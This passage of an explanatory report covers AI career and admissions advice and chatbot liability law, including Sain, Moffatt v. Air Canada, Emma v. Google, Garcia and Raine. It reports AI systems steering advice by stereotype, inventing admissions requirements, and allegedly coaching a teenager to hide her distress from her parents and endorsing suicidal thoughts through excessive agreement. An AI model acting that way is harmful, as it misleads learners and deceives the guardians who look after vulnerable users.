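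These values don't meet the researchers' target for middle-income students, which was a score between 0.2 and 0.6 at 6,000 to 8,000 km. The formula gives 0.05 at 6,000 km and even less beyond that. Distance is also a poor measure of the barriers students face. A distant university with a full scholarship scores no better than an expensive one in the same country, and every university in a student's own country scores a perfect 1, whatever it charges. The formula also omits visa rules, language and family ties. Shailya and colleagues admit that their λ values may not match real financial or visa barriers. The counts of recommendations by country are more reliable because they don't depend on the formula, though the three models tested are much smaller and older than those in current products.

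### When different advice is justified

Advice is steering when a person's identity affects it only through a guess about what people of that kind usually want or can achieve. Identity can also affect advice for good reasons. Nationality determines which visa a student needs, and family income affects which fees they can pay, so an assistant that ignored them would give worse advice. If Claire says that she has a baby and wants to work three days a week, the assistant should put part-time work near the top of her list, even though this matches a stereotype.

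Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed nothing about herself is discrimination, even if women on average value flexibility more than men do and the models are simply predicting that preference. They also cite research in which gender differences in the demand for family-friendly terms shrank once the long-term cost in pay was made clear. Their argument is persuasive, mainly because the assistant can ask Claire whether pay or flexibility matters more to her instead of guessing.

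Pay is a harder case. Geiger and colleagues note that women often negotiate less aggressively because employers penalise them when they push. If so, a lower target might be realistic advice for a woman. But an assistant can leave that decision to Claire by giving her the same target as Daniel and warning her about a possible backlash. If it lowers the number without telling her, she has no way of knowing that it made the decision for her.

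Relevant information can also narrow advice too much. *Generating job recommendations for people with schizophrenia* describes a test in which Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 suggested jobs from the hospital discharge summaries of 450 patients with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and 50 people without a psychiatric diagnosis. A diagnosis can matter when someone needs adjustments at work, but both models heavily favoured entry-level jobs and offered little variety. A discharge summary contains little about a person's skills, so a cautious assistant would ask about them before suggesting jobs.

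A product maker can test for steering by changing one user trait, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether it can justify any difference in the answers. A public employment service with its own career chatbot, such as Austria's, can do the same. Learners can't easily run this test because they see only their own answers. Equal treatment also doesn't guarantee good advice. The neutral assistant in the career-plan experiment avoided stereotyping women, but about 60% of the plans for both sexes recommended male-dominated jobs.

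### A skew that everyone receives

Comparing the advice given to matched people can't reveal a bias that affects all of them equally. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for their top five recommendations on questions such as what to study and which career to choose. AI appeared in nearly every list of subjects to study and in 61% of career lists. These recommendations may be good advice, since nobody knows how often AI ought to appear.

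The researchers compared the models' salary estimates with 2,004 US job records, half of them for AI jobs. They matched each AI job with a non-AI job of the same occupation, state, industry and level. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, and all 11 overestimated more for AI jobs. When the researchers changed only a job's title to an AI one, the estimates rose by about 10%, while the recorded salary difference between matched jobs was under 3%.

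The benchmark may exaggerate this bias. The records give the "prevailing wage", a standard rate for that kind of work in that area, but employers can pay more. If they pay well above that rate for AI skills, some of the apparent overestimate is accurate. The models also had no web search, which students using current chatbots usually have. Even so, Trabelsi and colleagues raise an awkward problem for companies that sell both AI and career advice, because their products may favor the AI industry without anyone intending it.

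### Wrong deadlines and invented requirements

Applicants also rely on chatbots for plain facts. In a UK survey reported in Wonkhe's *Three ways prospective students are using AI when applying to higher education*, 48% of respondents had used AI to explore their options, and 52% of those, or about a quarter of everyone surveyed, had looked up entry requirements. In the United States, about one in five high school students have dropped a college from their list because of information from a chatbot, according to Education Week (2026). Some of them presumably had good reason to. But a student who wrongly believes that a course requires chemistry may never apply, and the university then has no chance to correct the mistake.

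Few studies have measured error rates. In *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, Daitx and Amar (2025) tested 14 versions and settings of AI models on questions about admissions, visas and scholarships. Both work for ApplyBoard, a company that helps students apply to universities abroad, and they judged the answers against the company's internal material. Scores on their overall "hallucination" index, where lower is better, ranged from 0.23 for two Gemini 2.5 models to 0.37 for GPT-OSS 20b, a small downloadable model from OpenAI. The index also penalises irrelevant material and claims that may be true but have no support in the references, so a score of 0.23 does not mean that 23% of answers were wrong.

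The kind of mistake they describe is more useful than the index. Some models were given the official list of required documents and still added plausible extra items. Settings that make a model reason at length before answering often made this worse. GPT-5's score for keeping to the references fell from 0.67 to 0.60. An invented requirement can waste an applicant's time and money, or discourage them from applying.

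None of this shows how often AI tools invent courses or qualifications. The closest evidence comes from the salary audit by Geiger and colleagues, which included graduates of fictional universities, such as Hogwarts, and of fraudulent ones that the authorities had closed. The recommended salaries varied widely between versions of ChatGPT. However, the prompt requested only a figure, which made the model less likely to question the degree.

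General chatbots get local facts wrong because they often lack the particular institution's rules. *AdvisorX (2025)* describes an early test in which ChatGPT answered broad questions about teaching careers well but had no access to the university policies that many advising questions depend on. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications (2026)* notes that colleges also often update requirements and deadlines without any central notice, so a model that relies on its training data can easily give last year's deadline.

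The usual remedy is *retrieval*, in which the product finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes such a system for the University of South Carolina. The system cites the policy behind each answer so that students can check it, and it does not draw up personal study plans. Torkian and Zhou consider these limits necessary because a wrong answer can lead to registration errors or delay a student's graduation.

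A chatbot that retrieves its answers from documents can repeat the errors in them. *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (The Markup, 2026) reports that some Californian community colleges use chatbots that draw on question-and-answer libraries maintained by hand, and that these give wrong answers when the entries go out of date. In Los Angeles, staff at nine colleges review their library at least once or twice a year, an official told inewsource (2026). On that schedule, if a deadline changes just after a review, the chatbot could give the old date for six months or more. Santa Monica's college district has moved to a ChatGPT-based system that reads the college website instead, but a wrong date on the website can still lead to a wrong answer, and only the college can correct the website.

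## When careless advice creates liability

An applicant who loses a university place because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline would most naturally sue for negligence. To win, the applicant has to show that a person or company owed them a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or group. They must also show that the person or company was careless and that this caused their loss.

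A learner who receives bad guidance usually loses money or an opportunity but suffers no injury or property damage. Lawyers call this *pure economic loss*, and courts are much more reluctant to award compensation for it than for physical harm. Judges fear making the author of a false statement compensate everyone it misled, which could be far more people than a careless driver could hit. Claims over bad advice therefore succeed only under fairly narrow conditions, which judges developed for human advisers.

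### Why courts refuse claims for poor teaching

American lawyers use the term *educational malpractice* for a claim that a school taught, placed or supervised a student badly. US courts have rejected such claims almost everywhere. The Supreme Court of Iowa did so in Moore v. Vanderloo (1986) and restated its five reasons in 2001, in *Sain v. Cedar Rapids Community School District*, on FindLaw:

- Judges have no adequate standard for deciding whether teaching was careless.
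- Nobody can say with confidence what the student lost.
- Schools could face a flood of lawsuits.
- Schools need room to run their own affairs.
- Legislatures already set standards for education, and courts are reluctant to interfere.

A student who sued over a bad AI tutor would face several of these problems. Even in the Turkish maths experiment, where students with GPT Base did worse on average, nobody could say what a particular student would have scored without it, or what any lost marks were worth.

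The last two reasons are less convincing against a software company, because they rest on respect for schools and legislatures. The standard of care may also be easier to define. GPT Tutor's safeguards avoided the loss in the same experiment, so a student could argue that a careful company would have added similar ones. The student would still need a court to depart from a rule that American judges have almost always followed.

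### The counsellor and the basketball scholarship

Bruce Sain played high school basketball in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and hoped for a university scholarship. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs much of American college sport, let first-year students compete in its top division only if they had taken enough approved courses. In his final year, 1995-96, Sain needed an approved English course in each of three terms. He passed the first but disliked the second, English Literature, and asked his guidance counsellor about switching. By Sain's account, the counsellor suggested a new course called Technical Communications and told him the NCAA would approve it.

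The school left the new course off the list it sent to the NCAA. Sain passed the course, accepted a full five-year scholarship from Northern Illinois University, and learned after graduating that he was a third of a credit short in English. The NCAA refused to make an exception, and he lost the scholarship.

Sain sued the school district, and a judge dismissed the case before trial as a claim of educational malpractice. The Supreme Court of Iowa revived it by five votes to two. The majority reasoned that Sain was complaining about one piece of information he had asked for and relied on, not about how the school taught, so a court could decide whether the counsellor had taken reasonable care in providing it without judging teaching methods.

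Because there had been no trial, the court had to assume that Sain's account was true. Its ruling established that a student could bring such a claim, but did not decide whether the counsellor had been careless. Reid (2001) reports in *Iowa's High Court Holds Counselors Liable* that the district's lawyer said that the counsellor denied discussing NCAA eligibility with Sain, and that the NCAA later approved the course.

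Sain's claim was for *negligent misrepresentation*, which means carelessly giving false information on which another person reasonably relies and loses by it. The court based its test on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, and applied it more narrowly than the text requires. A student has to show that:

1. the defendant is in the business or profession of supplying information to others;
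2. the information was false;
3. the defendant did not take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it;
4. the defendant meant it to guide the student, or a limited group that included the student, in this kind of decision;
5. the student was justified in relying on it; and
6. relying on it caused the student a financial loss.

The first judge thought this kind of claim covered only business dealings, partly because the Restatement refers to "business transactions". The majority disagreed and held that the duty to take care depends mainly on what the adviser does for a living. The school paid its counsellor to advise students, and a counsellor knows what students will use the information for and is not bargaining against them. Someone who gives information as a favour, or in passing while providing a different service, does not owe this duty.

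The majority also limited the claim to false information, which excludes personal opinions, statements about what someone intends to do, and silence. The court rejected the part of Sain's suit based on the school's failure to send the course to the NCAA. His main claim also had a possible weakness, because "the NCAA will approve it" could be a prediction rather than a statement of fact. Neither side had raised the point, so the court left it open.

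These limits exclude much of the harm that AI guidance can cause. Steering will rarely amount to negligent misrepresentation, even when researchers can measure it precisely, because a skewed salary target or list of universities may contain no false statement. An invented entry requirement or a wrong deadline fits that claim much better.

Justice Linda Neuman, who dissented with one colleague, thought sharing knowledge in a school was different from selling information. She warned that the ruling would apply to every student, whether they excelled at sport, music or debate, and would discourage counsellors from advising at all. An official at the American Counseling Association similarly told Reid that counsellors might become "a little more skittish".

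The worry about the number of claims is stronger for a chatbot, which can answer more questions in a day than a counsellor does in a year. The worry about discouraging advice seems weaker, because a product maker can have its assistant cite the official rule, as Carolina Guide already does, whereas a nervous counsellor may stop answering. Some students would still lose out if companies responded by making their assistants refuse every difficult question.

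Sain binds only Iowa's courts. The majority acknowledged that no other jurisdiction had recognised such a claim by a student against a school counsellor. It also noted that some states have statutes protecting public schools from such claims, and cited cases from California and South Carolina. A student elsewhere can use the court's reasoning but can't count on a judge accepting it.

### Specific mistakes in English law

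English courts have been more willing to examine professional decisions in education. In Phelps v Hillingdon London Borough Council (2000), a council's educational psychologist failed to identify a pupil's dyslexia, and the pupil did not get the teaching she needed. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the psychologist owed the pupil a duty of care and that the council was liable for the psychologist's negligence.

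A similar claim would have been much harder to bring in Iowa, where complaints about placing a student in the wrong educational setting count as educational malpractice. But the English judges also limited such claims. Lord Nicholls distinguished specific, identifiable mistakes from a general complaint that a child had received an inadequate education. His example of a specific mistake was a teacher who carelessly teaches the wrong syllabus for an external exam and causes a financial loss that the student can prove.

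An AI tutor could make the same mistake, for instance by preparing a student for the wrong exam board's syllabus. A student who merely learned less than they would have from a better tutor would struggle to win a claim in England, as in Iowa.

### When a company answers for its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's careless advice concerns plane tickets. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But under the rule on the page it linked to, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare for two flights and applied within a week of the first booking. Air Canada conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did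 not pay the refund.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

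The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check one against the other. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

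The decision has little weight as a precedent. As Business Law Today notes, the tribunal is not a court, and its rulings do not bind judges. In a message to a legal mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. So Rivers never had to decide a harder case, in which a company tests its chatbot thoroughly and it still gives a wrong answer.

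A German court considered similar arguments more fully in May 2026. A cosmetic-treatment practice's chatbot had told website visitors that the practice's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither was. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued. The practice argued that a contractor had built the chatbot using only accurate texts, and that nobody controlled its individual answers. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the answers as the practice's own conduct because the practice had chosen to use the chatbot and could influence what it said. After the complaint, the practice had easily stopped the false claims with a new instruction and a keyword filter.

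The judges also rejected the defence that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. They reasoned that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that a business would be unlikely to install a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. But they left open whether a company is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with a leading question. This matters for sycophantic models, because a student who asks "this course counts, right?" may have helped to produce the error.

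DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German rulings as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. But the German case concerned unfair competition, so the court ordered the practice to stop making the claims and did not have to decide whether a misled patient could get compensation. The court had also allowed an appeal, so the ruling was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

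### How English courts may treat AI advice

No English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a company's behalf, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, tried to predict the answer in a legal statement published in July 2026. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, addresses how existing law applies when AI causes unintended harm.

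The statement is not binding, but judges may well take it seriously. English courts have cited and followed the Taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement will be less useful to state schools than to companies because, according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it leaves out issues that arise when public authorities use AI.

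A company could be liable for a chatbot's false statement if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf or indicates that the chatbot's statements are true. A court would probably find that a business does one of these when it puts a chatbot on its own website, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Someone who passes on text labelled as AI output, without knowing whether it is true, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. A college that calls its chatbot "your admissions adviser" therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that lists ChatGPT among useful websites.

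An employer cannot be liable for an AI's mistakes in the same way that Hillingdon was liable for its psychologist, because AI is not a legal person. The employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. If a council replaced that psychologist with a screening program, a pupil would usually have to show that a person or organisation had been careless in designing, testing or using it.

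When a business uses a chatbot to talk to its customers, the separate company that developed the model or app is unlikely to count as the one making the chatbot's statements, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. It could still be liable for careless design. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. A company that trains a general-purpose model is usually unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee.

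For pure economic loss, the learner must also show that the company took on responsibility towards them. The Taskforce's draft suggested that a developer generally takes on this responsibility only if it knows that people are likely to act on the advice for a known purpose, according to HSF Kramer's summary, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final version largely kept the draft's positions. CareerVillage's Coach and OpenAI's College Planner each have an obvious purpose, but the models inside them could be used for almost anything.

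The statement also suggests that an app's developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates to reduce risks. This could apply to Khan Academy, which studies transcripts and revises its tutor. It seems odd to increase a company's legal exposure because it tried to prevent harm. A&O Shearman argues that stopping updates would make harm more likely and leave the company in a worse position if a court found that it owed a duty anyway. That should persuade most product makers to keep updating, though one confident that it owes no duty may still prefer to do less.

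The draft's factors for deciding whether a user's reliance was reasonable include how the company marketed the tool, whether it was meant for consumers or professionals, and what society expects of language models. People have more reason to rely on chatbots as they become more accurate, so the last factor could help learners over time. Courts would also look at the user's prompts, which may show how well the user understood the tool.

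Under the rule of *contributory negligence*, a user who was partly at fault may get less compensation. In the statement's example, a driver follows an AI's route across soft, tidal sands despite knowing the likely danger, then claims the cost of recovering the car. Courts are less likely to blame ordinary users than businesses. A student who trusts a false entry requirement usually has a better case than the driver, because nothing about the requirement looks dangerous.

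**Professionals who use AI.** Professionals must take the same reasonable care with AI as with the rest of their work. They are likely to be negligent if they don't check that a system suits the task or don't oversee its output. They could also be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have. The statement's example is an auditor with far too many transactions to check by hand. That argument would be hard to apply to careers advisers today, because the evidence that AI improves their advice is modest. They are more likely to be found negligent for forwarding a chatbot's list of entry requirements without checking it.

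### Sain's case with a chatbot

Suppose Sain's school had given him an AI assistant for course planning instead of a counsellor. He asks whether he can drop English Literature for Technical Communications and still meet the NCAA's English requirement. The assistant replies, "Yes, Technical Communications is an approved core course."

The chatbot's reply is false and clearly a statement of fact rather than a prediction, and Sain has a written record of it. In the real case, the two sides disagreed about whether the counsellor had mentioned the NCAA at all, so on this point Sain's claim is stronger in the chatbot version.

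The school would find it hard to deny responsibility for the answer. It chose the assistant and offered it to students for course planning, so under the reasoning in Moffatt the assistant's statements are the school's own. Course planning is also close enough to a counsellor's work to meet Iowa's requirement that the defendant be in the business of supplying information. A claim over the same answer from a homework tutor would be weaker, because the information would be incidental to the tutor's main purpose.

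Showing what the school knew would be a bigger problem for Sain. In Iowa, the duty depends partly on whether the counsellor knows why the student needs the information, but nobody at the school reads the chat. Sain could argue that a school offering course-planning advice should expect athletes to ask about NCAA rules. The English draft supports a similar argument, as it suggests that a company can be liable to a group, such as visitors to a website, without knowing who they are or exactly what its chatbot told them.

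The claim is probably weakest on carelessness. A counsellor who promises, without checking, that a course will count has been careless. With an AI assistant, the court has to examine what people did before the conversation. If nobody gave the assistant the current NCAA list or tested it with questions about eligibility, Sain has a good argument. The Hamm judges reasoned this way when they found that the practice should have expected questions about its doctors' qualifications. But if the school supplied the list, tested the assistant properly and promptly fixed the errors it found, it may have taken reasonable care. Sain would then lose this claim, even though he lost his scholarship because of a false answer, and might have to argue that the product itself was defective.

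The school could also argue that Sain should have checked the NCAA's list himself. This argument is somewhat stronger than Air Canada's. Moffatt did not have to check one part of the airline's website against another, but the NCAA is a separate organisation and has the final say. But students use a school's assistant partly because they don't know where to find the official rules. A clear warning beside the answer would help the school, though how much would depend on its wording and on how the school had promoted the assistant.

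The link between the answer and the loss is fairly clear. Sain was already enrolled in English Literature, which the NCAA had approved, so he would probably have qualified if he had stayed. His high school might argue that the loss was too uncertain at the time, because Northern Illinois offered the scholarship only after he switched. But Sain had asked the question to stay eligible for such an offer. A court can also calculate the value of the scholarship, unlike the harm from a year of poor teaching.

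Sain could also sue the product maker. If the company sold the assistant for course planning, it knew what students would use the answers for. But the assistant gave advice on the school's behalf, so Sain would have to show that the company designed or tested it carelessly and had taken on responsibility for students' financial interests. The company could then owe compensation for an error that came from the underlying model and have no contractual right to recover the money from the model developer.

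Suppose Sain had instead asked a free general chatbot at home. His loss would be the same, but most other parts of his claim would be weaker. The company tells users that the text comes from AI and may contain mistakes, which under the English statement makes a court less likely to treat the answer as the company's own. A Munich court took a stricter view of AI summaries in search results, holding that they were the search company's own content (LG München I, 2026), but that case concerned false claims about businesses, not advice to a user.

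The company could owe Sain a duty even if it charged him no fee. The Iowa majority accepted that an adviser's financial interest can be indirect, and a chatbot company may benefit commercially from its free users. But Iowa law limits the duty to a fairly small group that the adviser means to guide in a particular kind of decision. A general chatbot answers questions from almost anyone on almost any subject, so Sain would struggle to show that he belonged to such a group.

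Sain would also find it harder to prove carelessness, because no developer can test its model on every course at every American high school. His best argument might be that the company should have trained the model to send students to the official list when the model did not have the current rules. The company could reply that it was unreasonable for him to rely on a general chatbot with no connection to his school or the NCAA.

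OpenAI's marketing could improve Sain's chances. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* sets out the argument that a company selling an "intelligent assistant" should be responsible for providing advice as good as a human secretary's. By the same reasoning, a feature called College Planner could be compared with a college counsellor. If Sain had used it to plan his application for a sports scholarship, OpenAI could hardly claim not to know that students would rely on it for such decisions. The company could still point to the terms Sain accepted when he opened his account, and the Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of deciding who bears the loss when AI causes harm.

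## When the product itself is defective

If a school tested its course-planning assistant properly and the assistant still gave a false answer, a student may have no claim for carelessness. *Product liability* is another possible basis for a claim. Under strict product liability, the court judges the product rather than the care taken in making it, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the company made a promise or that they had a relationship with an adviser.

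Suppose a 15-year-old asks an AI tutor for a chemistry experiment to do at home. The tutor suggests one without mentioning that it needs ventilation, and the fumes damage her lungs. To win a strict liability claim, she has to show that the tutor is a product, that it had a defect, and that the defect caused a kind of harm the law covers. A lung injury clearly qualifies. It is harder to show that the tutor is a defective product, a question courts have only begun to consider for chatbots.

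### Design defects and missing warnings

A *design defect* is a fault in the plan for a product that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, rather than a fault in one item, such as a cracked bottle. California, where families have filed many of the chatbot suits, has two tests for it, which its Supreme Court set out in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978). A product fails the first test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the second, the injured person must show that the design caused the harm, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A jury can consider how serious the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

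The chemistry student could have a good case under the second test. The company could have instructed the tutor to give safety precautions with every practical experiment, or never to suggest home experiments to children. Either change would cost little, so the company would struggle to justify leaving it out.

In a *failure to warn* claim, the plaintiff argues that the company didn't tell people about a danger. If a tutor is good at algebra but unfit for laboratory work, for example, its maker could tell schools and parents. California law requires warnings only about risks the company knew about or could have known about from the science available at the time. These claims therefore depend heavily on internal test results, transcripts and complaints, most of which only the company has.

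### The suit over a school laptop

A North Carolina family's suit against Google combines both kinds of claim. The family filed it in a California state court on 2 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026). Their 13-year-old daughter, called Emma in the complaint, came close to suicide in March 2026. *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, describes the suit as the first known case accusing Google of negligence over the AI built into its Chromebook laptops.

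In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the family's lawyers say that Emma came across Google's AI through an ordinary search on her school-issued laptop, without looking for a chatbot. In December 2025, they say, she began heavily using AI Mode, a conversational part of Google Search that runs on Gemini, and by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month. The family alleges that Gemini convinced her that she had several serious psychological disorders, gave her information about suicide and coached her on hiding her distress from her parents.

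Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT but not Google Search, which gave her access to AI Mode. So even a school that uses its on/off switches can end up supplying the kind of chatbot it meant to exclude. In the week of the suit, Google announced that it would disable several tools for students by default, but these did not include the AI features in search.

Separate monitoring software eventually flagged a document Emma was writing. The family's lawyers say the alert reached a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier, and that the counsellor warned Emma's parents in time. The family says Google's own products never sent an alert.

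The family is suing Google and its parent company, Alphabet, for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, fraudulent concealment, infliction of emotional distress and breach of California's new law on companion chatbots. The design claim can draw on choices that Google controlled, such as whether AI Mode opened in a 13-year-old's school account and what happened when she kept bringing up self-harm.

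The lawyers cite KORA, a nonprofit research project, as evidence that Google knew of the danger. KORA gave Gemini 3 Flash, the model released in December, failing marks on dozens of measures of how it handled young people's mental health. Those marks would help to show that the risk was discoverable, but they wouldn't show the family's further allegation that Google's executives knew about it before the release to be true.

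Google told AFP that it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. It says AI Mode has self-harm safeguards and protections against bypassing them. One of the family's lawyers replied that Emma could keep going back. The family also alleges that Google gives ordinary users full transcripts of their AI conversations but withholds them for student accounts. If that is true, Google will find it harder to argue that the school or the parents should have noticed.

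The case is at a very early stage. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that it has moved from state to federal court in California, and no court had ruled on the allegations when Bot Mutiny covered them on 6 November. An early dispute may be over which state's law applies. North Carolina, where Emma lives, doesn't allow strict liability in product cases, so under its law the family would have to prove that Google was careless.

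### Whether a chatbot is a product

The best-known ruling on this question came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company, which runs a service called Character.AI where users talk to customisable characters, along with its founders and Google. She filed the case in a Florida federal court in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with the characters. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and not from the ideas or expressions in it.

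This distinction goes back to cases about books. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because product law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as a technical tool, like a compass. They suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

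The chemistry student's claim could therefore depend on how her lawyers describe it. If they argue that one reply was wrong, she is in much the same position as the mushroom pickers. Her claim is closer to Garcia's if they argue that the company released a tutor for children with no check on practical experiments. Lawyers have a strong incentive to describe a bad answer as a missing safeguard, and judges may struggle to tell the two apart, because designing a language model largely means shaping what it writes.

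Conway also let the product claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google had made a component. Garcia had alleged that Google played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A model developer could face a similar claim if it helps a tutoring company build a product, although selling access to a general model may not be enough.

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several families' suits, including Garcia's, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. When she ruled, Conway assumed Garcia's allegations were true, and other judges are free to disagree with her ruling.

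### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began using ChatGPT in September 2024, partly as a study aid, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of the complaint. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence.

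The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article. They also argue that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The second argument could be powerful because it suggests that a safer design was available and that OpenAI already knew how to build it.

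OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it. The family must prove causation even under strict liability, so his earlier history could matter a great deal. OpenAI can present the referrals as evidence of a working safeguard, while the family can reply that the system detected danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation.

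The case is still undecided. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that Raine and about a dozen similar suits be handled together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one judge manage evidence and shared legal issues, but it does not decide liability. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had 33 suits by 1 December. Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI separately, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

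According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, the coordinated suits arise from GPT-4o, which OpenAI once made too agreeable. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. If the plaintiffs win, courts may treat excessive agreement as a design defect. That could help a student whose AI tutor agreed to a dangerous plan, but probably not one whose tutor accepted a wrong algebra answer, because a failing grade isn't a physical injury.

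In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss a related federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The suit can now proceed alongside the state cases and may reach a different result.

### Section 230 and free speech

American internet companies have two further defences. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a forum from liability for its users' posts. In September 2026 a California federal judge relied on it to dismiss a suit against Google over scam apps in its app store, although the plaintiffs may revise their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig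 Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

A chatbot's reply is different because the company's own system composes it. Computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson notes in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in one case that Section 230 probably wouldn't cover generative AI. Gorsuch's remark isn't binding, and Conway's ruling in Garcia's case doesn't settle the question because Character Technologies didn't raise Section 230 when it asked her to dismiss the case.

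Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by challenging a product's design. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), parents whose sons died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed because the parents were suing Snap as a product's designer, not as the publisher of anyone's message.

Google may have a somewhat better argument for immunity for AI Mode than OpenAI has for ChatGPT. Henderson points out that immunity could still plausibly cover a system that pieces together other people's material, as Google's search snippets do. AI Mode draws on web pages, so Google could argue that some of its answers are other people's information. That argument would be hard to extend to months of conversation about a girl's supposed disorders.

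Henderson also sees a perverse incentive in the law, because the more a company shapes its model's output to make it safer, the weaker its claim that the content came from someone else. Khan Academy supplies the exercises and decides when its tutor steps in, so it would be very unlikely to succeed in using Section 230 to defend Khanmigo's replies.

The other defence is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Henderson and two law professors, Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley, argue that AI output is probably protected, partly because developers may express themselves through a model and partly because users have a right to receive information. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, but she wasn't prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants hadn't explained to her satisfaction why words strung together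 by a language model should count as speech.

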